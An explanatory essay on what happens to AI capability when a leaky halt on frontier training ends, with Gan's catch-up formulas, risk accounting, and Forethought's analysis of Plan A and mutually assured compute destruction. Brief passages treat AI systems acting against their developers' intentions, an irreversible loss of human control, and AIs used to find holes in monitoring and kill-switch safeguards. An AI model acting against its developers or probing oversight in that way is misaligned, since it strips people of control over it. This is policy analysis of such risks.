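# What happens to AI capability when a leaky halt on frontier training ends

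## What a leaky training halt is and how capability could jump when it ends

Developers train a large AI model by running huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its answers improve. This takes *compute*, meaning the processing done by AI chips or the stock of chips available to do it. A *frontier training run* uses about as much compute as the largest runs so far, to make a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how to regulate AI, puts the doubling time of training compute since the early 2010s at about six months.

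Some researchers, campaigners and AI company employees want to slow or stop this growth temporarily, mainly so that safety research can catch up. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies for a six-month pause. In the summer of 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools for pacing AI development. Within days, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and policy plans, published *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The paper's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those kept for internal use. A government could enforce this by making companies use all their compute to run finished models for outside customers, which is called *inference*. Any chip not serving customers would sit idle, so frontier training would be impossible.

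Much of the work behind AI progress would continue during the halt. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data early and store it, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. Chip factories would also keep producing chips, since the rule covers only what companies do with the chips they have.

### What leaks and what builds up

A *leaky halt* is a stop on frontier training during which some relevant work continues. Some of this may be *covert work*, which breaks the halt and is hidden from the other parties. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose imagined illegal labs in a participating country renting chips abroad over the internet. How easily such labs could avoid detection depends partly on the halt's compute limit on training runs. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman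 points out that inspectors could monitor every run above 10^26 FLOP much more easily than every run above 10^20, and that monitoring any fixed limit gets harder as the world's stock of chips grows.

Countries that never joined the halt can work openly. Belrose expected their governments to invest more in AI while they could get ahead, and the least cautious researchers to go to work for them. The pause under discussion in 2023 partly addressed this. As Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes it, participants would refuse to export advanced chips to governments outside the deal.

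The remaining leak is *sub-threshold work*, which is training and research small enough for the halt to allow. In Alexander's account, smaller models would be allowed, or would at most need a regulator's approval. Belrose thought developers would exploit this, for instance by building a model that has fewer parameters (the internal numbers) than GPT-4 but makes better use of them. Better enforcement would not stop this leak, because the work breaks no rules.

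Chips also accumulate during a halt. Belrose assumed that the processing a given sum buys doubles every 2.5 years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only about 1.7-fold over a two-year halt. Gan has a lab's compute doubling every six months, or growing 16-fold in two years. The figures differ so much because Belrose's covers only better value for money, while a lab's compute also grows when the lab buys more chips. The build-up during a short halt therefore depends mostly on whether companies keep spending.

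Methods also accumulate. *Algorithmic progress* means finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers can look for them without a frontier run, though some improvements appear or help only at large scale. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes how a stock of unused methods could form under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the US and China. Companies could study new algorithms but would have to publish them, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. Anyone who then broke the deal could start using all the forbidden methods almost at once.

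Finally, a covert project or a country outside the deal may have models that it has kept secret.

An *overhang* is capability that developers could add quickly, once allowed to, because its inputs, such as chips and methods, have built up unused. AI Impacts suggests measuring it in factors of ten of training compute. A hidden model doesn't really count as overhang, since somebody has already turned the inputs into capability. A *capability jump* is a rise in the best known AI capability, soon after a halt ends, that is clearly faster than the trend before it. The jump is real if developers quickly make new capability from stored inputs after the restart, and merely revealed if the capability already existed and the world now learns of it. A real jump takes at least as long as a training run, so the rules of the restart can slow it down. Those rules come too late for a hidden model that is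 already finished. One halt could end in both kinds of jump, particularly if a covert project has been using its hidden model to speed up its own research.

### Where the overhang worry came from

The idea is older than any campaign for a pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Hard takeoff* (2008), thought that hardware had run so far ahead of AI theory that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) sets out an argument that he and Carl Shulman had just given at a conference. If hardware limits AI, the first human-level system will run on about the biggest machine anyone can afford, with little left over for more copies. If software is the limit, chips keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and once they find it they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg called the surplus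 a "hardware overhang", and AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term the same way. In this older sense the spare chips run a finished system, whereas in the debate about pauses they mostly train a bigger one.

Sandberg and Shulman were thinking of a delay that nobody chose. Sandberg raised the idea of deliberately slowing chip progress as a precaution, but then asked who would want that. By 2023 the same reasoning had become an argument against waiting. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably make later progress slower, partly because there would be less of a compute overhang. Slower progress, he wrote, would leave more time to solve the safety problem.

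Belrose made the fullest version of the argument in September 2023, during a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. Belrose argued that a pause would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, push AI research underground and into laxer countries, and raise the chance of a sudden leap in capability. The leap would come from a hardware overhang. Most pause proposals left chip development alone, so if governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately train on hardware that had been improving for years. Belrose accepted that a gradual exit would shrink the effect but not that it would remove it, because the hardware that developers could legally train on would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also did not expect a gradual exit, because pressure to end the pause quickly would grow as countries outside the deal caught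 up.

Stein-Perlman thinks the general claim that slowing AI creates an overhang is far too strong. Some ways of slowing it, such as making compute more expensive, don't create a stock of cheap chips. Even a cap on training compute leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly (or developers get round it) and they can then largely return to where they would have been. The cap could end suddenly if it had an expiry date, a court struck it down, or a government lifted it for fear of a rival's advance. Stein-Perlman rates a sudden end as plausible but far from inevitable. It is harder to say whether developers could return to their old path.

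### Resuming or catching up

Stein-Perlman starts from two deliberately simple pictures. In one, progress *resumes* at its old rate from the point where it stopped, so a two-year halt delays every later capability by two years. In the other, an underlying curve of progress keeps rising during the halt, and developers *catch up* with it once they are allowed to train again. A leading company that halts alone would give up its lead in the first picture but soon regain it in the second.

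One way to judge which is closer to the truth is to ask how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, most progress comes from compute, and a developer with enough chips can make a large jump in capability. If it would have been far worse, catching up depends on whether researchers can still find the missing methods during a halt. It would help to have a past example of a technology whose main input grew steadily until an outside event stopped its use. Stein-Perlman doubted that good cases exist, though Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, has since looked for them.

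Stein-Perlman's own answer is somewhere in between, though nobody knows exactly where. Full catch-up is unlikely because developers learn by doing. A team would do better on a 10^28 FLOP training run if it had done one of 10^27 the year before. AI progress also speeds up further progress, since better models help with research, bring in revenue to fund more chips, attract investors and staff, and produce useful data. A halt on new models weakens all of these effects, so the capability trend that developers would be catching up to also rises more slowly. Without a halt, however, some frightening new capability might turn the public or governments against AI and slow progress anyway. Stein-Perlman judges that the feedback speeds progress up on balance. That seems right, but it argues only against full catch-up, and a large partial catch-up remains quite possible.

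The post illustrates this with a graph of progress over time, where the vertical axis can stand for capability or for the size of the largest training run. The red line shows progress with no pause. The other three lines show the same pause followed by different amounts of overhang. The purple line, with near-full overhang, climbs steeply after the pause until it has nearly rejoined the red one. The green line, with no overhang, returns to its old slope and stays behind. The blue line, with some overhang, runs between them.

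### Time bought at different capability levels

The *time bought* at a given capability level is the date developers reach that level with the halt, minus the date they would have reached it without one.

An invented example shows why the level matters. Suppose the best model scores 100 on an index when a two-year halt begins, and the score would have risen by 10 points a year without the halt. If progress resumes at its old rate, developers reach every higher score two years late. If instead stored chips and methods let them gain 20 points a year after the restart, they eventually catch up to the score they would have had without the halt, and then progress returns to its old rate. Years in the table run from the start of the halt.

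| Score | Reached without a halt | Reached with a halt and catch-up | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 100 | Year 0 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 110 | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | 18 months |
| 120 | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| 130 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | 6 months |
| 135 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.75 | 3 months |
| 140 | Year 4 | Year 4 | None |

The halt delays the dangerous capability by two years if it sits just above 100, but by only three months if it sits at 135. With a partial catch-up, the delay stops shrinking when the stored inputs run out. If that happens at 120 and progress drops back to 10 points a year, every level above 120 still arrives a year late. Gan derives an exact formula for a related case, in which compute keeps growing while a lab waits. In that case, the first milestone after the pause is delayed by the pause's full length, and the last one by less.

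The climb from 100 to 140 also takes two years after the restart, instead of four. In effect, the halt has moved two years from the higher capability levels to the lower ones. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable when very dangerous models are near, because researchers then have stronger systems to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Belrose's reading of history supports this view. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, and Belrose thinks their mostly theoretical work achieved very little. This is weaker evidence about a halt now, because researchers would have far more capable models to work with than anyone had in 2020.

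Leaks change these figures too. If a covert project reaches 110 after eighteen months of the halt, the halt has delayed that level by six months, whether or not anyone else knows. If the project announces its model on the day the halt ends, the best publicly known score rises from 100 to 110 that day, before anyone has started a new training run.

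## Mathematical models of a pause and restart

Gan calculates how fast a single AI company, or lab, would progress after a halt, using assumptions about how chips turn into research and research into capability. The model covers the *takeoff period*, which runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. A capability index, F, rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. A halt stops the lab's capability research somewhere on that scale while its stock of chips keeps growing.

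### From compute to capability

The lab splits its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. Capability rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The exponent ε sets how strongly research speed responds to research compute. Gan sets it to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research done with a model of capability F. It rises with F because better models help build their successors, and in Gan's scenario it grows tenfold over the takeoff period.

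Compute doubles every six months in the scenario. Under the square-root rule, research speed therefore doubles every 12 months even if the models don't improve, which is a growth rate γ of about 0.058 a month. Over 18 months, extra chips make research 2.8 times as fast and better models make it ten times as fast, for a 28-fold increase in all. Capability rises slowly at first and then quickly. The lab reaches the middle of the index in month 15.1 and covers the upper half in the last three months.

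Some of these numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The group judges that a full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which Gan reads as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also judges that the nearest rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan chose the rest, including the six-month doubling and the square-root rule, as illustrations. The length of the takeoff period is very uncertain. Gan cites published forecasts from the same group with medians from 9 to 18 months. The chance of a period longer than 3.6 years is one in ten in the fastest forecast, and the slowest gives the same chance of more than 15.5 years.

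### The catch-up formula

To see what a halt does, rearrange the capability equation so that everything about capability is on one side and everything about time is on the other:

dF/φ(F) = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt) dt

K₀ is the lab's starting compute. The left side means that each capability level takes a fixed amount of research to reach, whatever route the lab takes. The right side means that a month of work yields more research the later it comes. If we leave out a constant, a lab that works without interruption until month t_0 does e^(γt_0) − 1 units of research in total.

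Now suppose the lab stops at month z for δ months. It misses the research it would have done between month z and month z + δ, which comes to C = e^(γz)(e^(γδ) − 1) units. It has to make up those units before it can reach any higher level. A level that it would have reached in month t_0 therefore arrives in month t_p, where

e^(γt_p) = e^(γt_0) + C

The missing amount C stays the same from then on, but the lab produces more each month, so it needs less time to make up C and the delay shrinks as capability rises.

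If a 12-month halt begins at the very start, e^(γδ) is 2 and C is 1, because research speed from chips alone doubles in 12 months. When training resumes, the lab has four times the compute and does research at twice its old pace. For the last milestone, e^(γt_0) is 2.83. Adding C gives 3.83, so the lab reaches that milestone at month 23.2 instead of month 18. This 5.2-month delay is from Gan's appendix, and the other dates in the table are calculated here from Gan's formula.

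| Capability index | Reached without a halt | Reached with a 12-month halt at the start | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| 0.10 | Month 6 | Month 15.3 | 9.3 months |
| 0.29 | Month 12 | Month 19.0 | 7.0 months |
| 0.49 | Month 15 | Month 21.1 | 6.1 months |
| 1 | Month 18 | Month 23.2 | 5.2 months |

So catch-up is partial here, and the delay remaining at the end of the climb is somewhat less than half the length of the halt. The capability jump is a faster climb after the restart, taking 11.2 months instead of 18, with no sudden increase on the day training resumes.

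Capability climbs much faster after a longer halt. By the same formula, a lab that waits 24 months completes the takeoff period in 6.5 months after the restart, and one that waits 36 months needs only 3.6. These halts still delay the last milestone by 12.5 and 21.6 months, a larger proportion of the halt's length than with the 12-month halt. However, everyone has much less time to react after the restart.

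The delay also depends on when the halt starts. A 12-month halt delays the last milestone by 5.2 months if it begins at the start and by 9.3 months if it begins in month 12. With the later halt, the lab misses twice as much research and has less time to make it up before the last milestone.

### Adding a leak

The lab in Gan's model complies with the halt, but the formula is easy to adapt to a leaky one. Suppose a quarter of the lab's research capacity continues in secret through a 12-month halt at the start. Under the square-root rule, this requires a sixteenth of the research compute, because the square root of one sixteenth is a quarter. Suppose also that the frontier effort can use the hidden results once the halt ends, perhaps because the company with the most chips was the one that cheated.

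The hidden team does a quarter of the missing research, so C falls from 1 to 0.75. When its work surfaces, it is at the level that full-speed work reaches in month 3.9. The last milestone then arrives in month 22.1, and the final delay falls from 5.2 months to about 4.1. The leak shortens the delay more at lower levels. Counting the hidden work, the longest delay at any level is 8.1 months rather than 12, and it occurs at the level the hidden team has reached when the halt ends.

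| Share of research compute that continues | Research speed during the halt | Surfaces at the full-speed level of | Final delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Month 0 | 5.2 months |
| 1 percent | A tenth | Month 1.7 | 4.8 months |
| 6.25 percent (a sixteenth) | A quarter | Month 3.9 | 4.1 months |
| 25 percent | A half | Month 7.0 | 2.8 months |

How much the revelation raises the best known capability depends on when the halt began. The one-sixteenth leak yields 3.9 months of full-speed progress whether the halt begins at the start or in month 12. If it begins at the start, capability rises from 0 to only about 0.06 on the index, because early progress is slow. If it begins in month 12, capability rises from 0.29 to 0.58.

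The square-root rule probably overstates how much work small hidden projects can do. Gan uses it to describe a lab whose compute changes while its staff and data stay the same. Under the rule, a secret team with a sixteenth of the chips would do a quarter of the work, but the team might also have only a sixteenth of the researchers, and would then do less.

### Risk per month and risk per step

Whether faster capability growth is more dangerous depends on the source of the danger. Gan separates two sources, following Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State risk* builds up over time, because a model of a given capability has another chance to act against its developers' intentions each month that they run it. *Step risk* builds up with progress, because each stronger model may have unforeseen properties. The lab takes that risk once per step, however long the step takes.

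A halt leaves the total step risk unchanged, since the lab still climbs through the same levels. State risk changes because the lab spends more months at the level where it waits and, since it climbs faster after the halt, fewer months at every level above.

For a 12-month pause at the start, the second effect is larger. Gan adds up the monthly risks into a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.386, which gives the 75 percent. The model the lab holds during the pause is the weakest in the scenario, so a year of waiting adds only 0.028 to H. Faster crossing afterwards subtracts 0.201, mostly near the top, where the lab covers the upper half of the index in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls by 4.7 points, to about 70 percent, even if safety research achieves nothing during the pause, because the overhang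 shortens the most dangerous stretch.

The benefit disappears if the lab pauses later, when the model it holds is more dangerous. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 raise the probability of catastrophe, and one that begins in month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

The size of the effect deserves little weight because it depends on Gan's assumptions. Gan assumes that state and step risk are equally large at full speed. If all the danger came from steps, the early pause would change nothing, and if it all came from states, the fall would be about 10 points. With a 36-month takeoff period, Gan finds a fall of 2.3 points. The benefit also depends on state risk rising with capability. If state risk were the same at every level, any pause would add risk by making the whole process longer. Gan also counts danger only until the takeoff period ends, assuming that the most capable AI can help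 keep its successors safe if humans still control it.

An early pause could even raise the probability of catastrophe. Gan assumes that step risk per month is proportional to speed, so a step carries the same risk whether the lab takes it quickly or slowly. But a lab that rushes may test each model less before it builds the next. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly risk, the rush after a halt makes each step riskier. If step risk per month grows with the square of speed, and the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the early pause in Gan's scenario raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. The pause starts to raise the probability when the exponent is about 1.6. The model shows that whether an overhang is dangerous depends on how steeply risk grows with speed, but it can't settle the question because nobody has measured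 that exponent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply similar accounting to technology as a whole. They object to earlier work that treats halting development as perfectly safe. If some risky technology already exists, they argue, further development can lower risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. They conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. In the 2024 version, they also explain Gan's result by noting that faster development means less time at each level of technology.

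They make the same exception. In a passage from their paper that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, they say that bringing risky experiments forward leaves cumulative risk unchanged unless the risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, faster growth adds what they call transition risk, their counterpart to step risk.

Their argument is about steady rates of growth, so it applies only partly to a halt. A halt followed by a rush is uneven, and under their exception unevenness itself adds risk. If risk rises with the square of speed, taking two steps in two years creates 1 + 1 = 2 units of risk at an even pace, but 0 + 4 = 4 if the lab takes both steps in the second year. But a halt on frontier training would leave most of the economy running, so society could keep getting richer and more willing to pay for safety while AI did not advance.

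### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumes that the rules don't affect the growth of compute, and this assumption produces the catch-up. If chips stopped accumulating during the halt and started again afterwards, every milestone would arrive 12 months late. A real halt would probably fall between these two cases. Companies could still spend revenue from customers on chips, but investors might be less willing to pay for data centres whose main use was illegal.

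Gan also assumes that the lab restarts with its skills intact, but Stein-Perlman points out that developers learn by doing. If the lab came back half as productive, the loss would exactly cancel the doubling from extra compute, and the halt would delay every level by 12 months. Better methods found during the halt would instead speed up progress after the restart.

The table shows the final delay from a 12-month halt at the start, with one assumption changed at a time. The takeoff period still lasts 18 months without a halt unless the row gives a different length.

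| Assumption | Final delay |
|---|---|
| Gan's scenario | 5.2 months |
| Compute doubles every 12 months | 7.6 months |
| Compute doubles every 24 months | 9.4 months |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | 2.8 months |
| Takeoff period lasts 9 months | 8.1 months |
| Takeoff period lasts 36 months | 2.0 months |
| Research is 20 percent less productive after the halt | 7.2 months |
| Research is 25 percent more productive after the halt | 3.5 months |

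The length of the takeoff matters about as much as any factor related to chips. In a slow takeoff, the lab has years of growing compute to make up one lost year, but in a fast takeoff it has only months, so most of the delay from the halt remains.

The other large omission is a rival country, which Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock*. The rival starts six months behind and advances partly through its own research and partly by borrowing the leader's methods. In the scenario, borrowing supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. Borrowing slows as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops alone.

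If both countries halt, the gap between them stays fixed, but the time to respond to cheating shrinks the later the cheating starts. A follower that begins secret full-speed work on the first day of the halt needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 8.6 months if it begins in month 12 and 5.7 if it begins in month 24, because it has more compute by then. Between equal rivals, a secret project that began in month 12 could complete the entire takeoff period in 11.2 months. A legal restart in month 12 would take just as long, since both projects have the same chips and need the same gain in capability.

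A cheater therefore gains more from a leak the longer the halt has lasted, which may limit how long a halt can last. In Gan's example of a planned 36-month pause, the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost more than the agreement is worth at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8. The payoffs are invented, so only the direction of the effect is informative. It suggests that the build-up of chips that makes the restart steep also makes the halt more likely to collapse early.

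The rival changes the risk figures even more than it changes the dates. In Gan's simulation, when both countries do safety research throughout a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 percent if the first country to finish its takeoff period ends the danger everywhere, and 79 percent if the second country's takeoff is still dangerous.

### Whether late months are worth more

With a 12-month halt at the start, the lab spends a year at the bottom of the index and most of a month less in the upper half, where three quarters of the danger arises if the lab runs at full speed. The halt helps on balance if safety research has no effect, but it may do more harm than good if researchers learn most from the strongest systems.

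Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, agrees with Stein-Perlman that time is more valuable late in AI development, and ties the increase in value to the arrival of human-level AI. Safety researchers can then probe the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", with very rapid safety progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. After that, he expects progress to slow to its earlier rate as the easy problems run out, and eventually to become very slow.

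Under that assumption, a pause of some months or a few years after human-level AI arrives is often the best policy. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is even worth reaching human-level AI sooner than planned, so that the waiting happens at that stage instead of earlier. The argument for this timing depends on the windfall, which Bostrom assumes and does not measure. The recommended lengths also depend on his choice to weigh only the interests of people alive today, for whom every year of waiting means more deaths from age and disease that advanced AI might have prevented. A note on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns readers not to fixate on the numbers, and says that Bostrom set aside the question of which timing would minimise existential risk.

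These calculations do not include overhang. Bostrom lists it separately, among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems before the jump. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control them.

Gan's model supports the argument for late pauses only if safety research is sufficiently more productive later. The value of an extra month of safety research is the knowledge it adds, multiplied by all the danger still ahead, minus the risk of standing still for that month. Early on, there is more danger ahead and less risk in waiting, so pausing early is better if safety research is equally productive throughout. Under that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start, with the capability researchers' compute moved to safety work, cuts the chance of catastrophe from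 75 to 15 percent. This 60-point drop is much larger than the 4.7 points from catch-up alone, but it depends on a productivity figure that Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments.

Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. When both conditions hold, the best time to pause is month 9.2, but the gain over pausing at once is only about 3 points. In all these cases the lab resumes at its old pace and leaves the extra compute to customers, so the figures apply to a restart without catch-up.

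A halt that begins late is also harder to maintain. The LessWrong post *AI breakout time* argues that the higher the capability level at which a halt begins, the less time a rogue developer needs to reach dangerous levels, because better models speed up research. Gan's scenario shows the same pattern. At full speed, the lab needs 1.2 months to go from 0.6 to 0.8 on the index and 0.7 months to go from 0.8 to 1. A 12-month halt starting at 0.8 would delay the last milestone by 11.6 months if everyone obeyed it. But by the end of that year, a secret project with a leading lab's usual research share could cover the remaining distance in about 11 days.

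## Estimates of what happens if an international deal collapses

Gan's examples run for one to three years. A deal between the United States and China could hold for a decade or more, allowing far more chips to accumulate before it ended. The most detailed plan for such a deal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out year by year. The group published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, the deal delays *superintelligence* (AI better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper) from 2030 to 2040. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

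The deal holds back automated AI research while the world keeps building chips. New chips go to new data centres. Where companies use them for research or training, foreign inspectors monitor the work and the companies publish it. Capability still rises, but in controlled steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that AI in the scenario matches top human professionals in basically every field by 2035.

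*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two reasons for continuing to produce chips. Governments can physically guard chips, whereas new methods leak to covert projects. Plentiful compute also lets developers choose safer methods that need more of it, such as keeping models that reason in readable text instead of switching to more efficient ones that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. But the same chips would speed up a race if the deal broke down.

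### Forethought's calculation

Forethought, a research group, calls this build-up "dry tinder". Its calculation covers the "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. This goes somewhat further than the takeoff period in Gan's model, but "takeoff" refers to both here.

The calculation uses the AI Futures Project's figures for compute growth, in which the world's stock grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about fivefold, each year from 2030. After three years, the stock is 126 times as large, which Forethought rounds to 100. It then grows at the same rate for one more year and at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year for the next six. This multiplies it by about another 80, which Forethought also rounds to 100. By 2040 the world has about 10,000 times as much compute as in 2030.

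Forethought then assumes that each tenfold rise in compute makes the takeoff five times as fast. A collapse in 2033 comes after two tenfold rises, so the takeoff runs 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A collapse in 2040 comes after four, so the factor is 625, which Forethought rounds to "about 600". A takeoff that would have lasted a year takes 15 days after a 2033 collapse and 14 hours after a 2040 collapse.

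The arithmetic is right, but the 2040 figure is uncertain. Forethought uses the midpoint of the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the slower growth after 2033, and the ends of that range give speed-ups of about 240 and 1,600.

Dividing a year by the speed-up also exaggerates the effect. A one-year takeoff already includes some acceleration, because without a deal developers would have kept adding chips during that year. If compute would otherwise have grown fivefold that year, the takeoff after a 2033 collapse would last about 26 days instead of 15.

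### How much depends on the factor of 5

Forethought credits the factor of 5 to the AI Futures Project. It probably comes from the plan's takeoff supplement, which describes the group's model of capability progress, according to a reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. But in the Lawfare interview, after the host raised the dry-tinder objection and credited it to Tom Davidson of Forethought, Kokotajlo gave a lower figure. He guessed that ten times the compute would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about ten times as fast. These figures almost exactly match the square-root rule that Gan uses, under which ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast.

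The table shows how long a takeoff that would have taken 365 days lasts after a collapse, using Forethought's simple division.

| Speed-up from tenfold compute | Collapse after one year (5 times the compute) | Collapse in 2033 (100 times) | Collapse in 2040 (10,000 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 118 days | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 3.2 times (square-root rule) | 163 days | 37 days | 3.7 days |
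| 2 times | 225 days | 91 days | 23 days |

The choice of factor matters more the longer the deal lasts, because the factor applies again with every tenfold rise in compute. The gap between 5 and 3 may exist because the square-root rule describes a lab with a fixed staff. Once AI does the research, extra chips also run extra researchers, which should make progress more sensitive to compute. However, Kokotajlo was talking about the takeoff itself, so the gap may only reflect uncertainty about the number.

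A commenter on the forum copy of Forethought's piece objects to the whole method because some research steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week to show results, more chips won't produce them sooner, and squeezing a year into a day would mean avoiding nearly every such delay at once. If unavoidable waiting makes up a tenth of a one-year takeoff, a collapse in 2040 leads to a takeoff of 37 days instead of 14 hours, and a collapse in 2033 to one of 50 days instead of 15. Nobody has measured that share, and it matters more for the 2040 estimate than whether the factor is 5 or 3.

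### What a collapse would cost

Most of the delay from a deal remains even if a very fast takeoff follows its collapse. Suppose a one-year takeoff would have begun at the start of 2030, but a deal freezes capability just before then and collapses at the start of 2033. Even if the takeoff is then faster by Forethought's factor of 25, superintelligence arrives in mid-January 2033 instead of at the start of 2031. The deal has delayed the start of the takeoff by three years and its end by just over two. However many chips accumulate, a faster takeoff can't reduce the delay by more than one year, the length of the original takeoff.

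The larger loss is time to react while capabilities are rising, when the systems are most dangerous. Forethought adds that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and methods for a very fast takeoff. Any one of them might gain a decisive advantage within a week or so by starting in secret. A government that feared this would be tempted to start first, so this build-up of chips and methods makes the deal less stable, as in Gan's model.

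How bad a collapse would be depends on what would have happened without the deal. Forethought argues that if an ordinary takeoff is already 99 percent likely to end in human extinction, making it 100 times as fast can't add much risk. But if the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented a runaway takeoff, the deal could create a new danger by supplying the missing compute just before it collapsed.

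Friedman reports that Plan A gives a 48 percent chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, 18 of the 48 percentage points fall in the first three years and 30 in the following seven. Most failures would therefore come after the first hundredfold rise in compute.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that, without preparation, a breakdown could easily leave the world in more danger than if nobody had slowed down. Its author still prefers a slowdown. He or she puts the chance of a great future at 20 percent without one, 50 percent with ten years of crude compute caps, and 95 percent with ten years of Plan A carried out well. The last figure assumes that events follow the scenario, so it can't be compared directly with the 48 percent.

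Forethought's calculation fits the early years of the deal better than the later ones. It treats software progress as paused from about 2030, with the whole takeoff still to come. In the scenario, AI has already made much of that progress under supervision by the late 2030s. A collapse in 2040 would speed up only the remaining progress, starting from AI systems that people had had years to study.

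### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, if the deal breaks down, the two sides remove the overhang by destroying the data centres built since the deal began, which leaves them with roughly the chips they had before. The plan's term for this is *mutually assured compute destruction*. Kokotajlo described it to Lawfare as a fail-safe, and said that Plan A could go ahead without it but would be riskier.

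The new data centres would have kill switches that either government could trigger. According to Forethought, the chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending encrypted messages that allowed them to run. Because someone might sabotage these devices, the plan adds a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its sites for long, so the owner would destroy the chips before the other side seized them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that placing the sites further from the rival would make it more likely that the countries fought over the chips, or that the chips survived because destroying them was not worth it.

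Each country would also keep some chips in "cold storage", out of its rival's reach and in proportion to what it had before the deal. Forethought puts these shares at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. By 2040, the United States would have had 35 percent of all compute, China 20 percent and everyone else 45 percent.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an earlier version of this idea, *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI. In Plan A, by contrast, the two sides agree beforehand to make their data centres easy to destroy.

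If the mechanism worked, it would remove the speed-ups in the table, which all come from extra chips. It could not remove published but forbidden methods, which anyone could start using after a collapse. Forethought argues that a cheater could quickly rebuild its stock of chips unless the other side also destroyed its chip factories and the robots that could build new ones.

### Objections to the mechanism

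Forethought doubts that the data centres would be destroyed in time. If the monitors took several days to notice a violation, the cheater might already have finished, or might have copied its model and methods elsewhere. It might also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for holes in the monitoring, so Forethought suggests building all AI systems to refuse such work. Under the square-root rule, inspectors would have about five weeks after a violation in 2033, so they could still act after a delay of a few days, but that delay would be too long for a 14-hour takeoff in 2040.

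A cheater could also disable the kill switches and fly in troops to hold its data centres. To prevent this, Forethought proposes barring each country's forces from the area around its own sites. Having more than two leading countries would complicate the deal further. If Europe caught up, China would be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

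Forethought's greatest worry is that a government would be able to destroy the data centres and choose not to. The threat of retaliation, which deters nuclear powers from attacking each other, would here deter each side from enforcing the deal. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed its data centres, China would lose its own as well, whereas both countries would keep theirs if China joined the race instead. Destruction would also leave China with a smaller share of the world's compute, since the chips in cold storage are mostly American. China would have reason to attack only if its leaders were still convinced that a fast takeoff threatened everyone.

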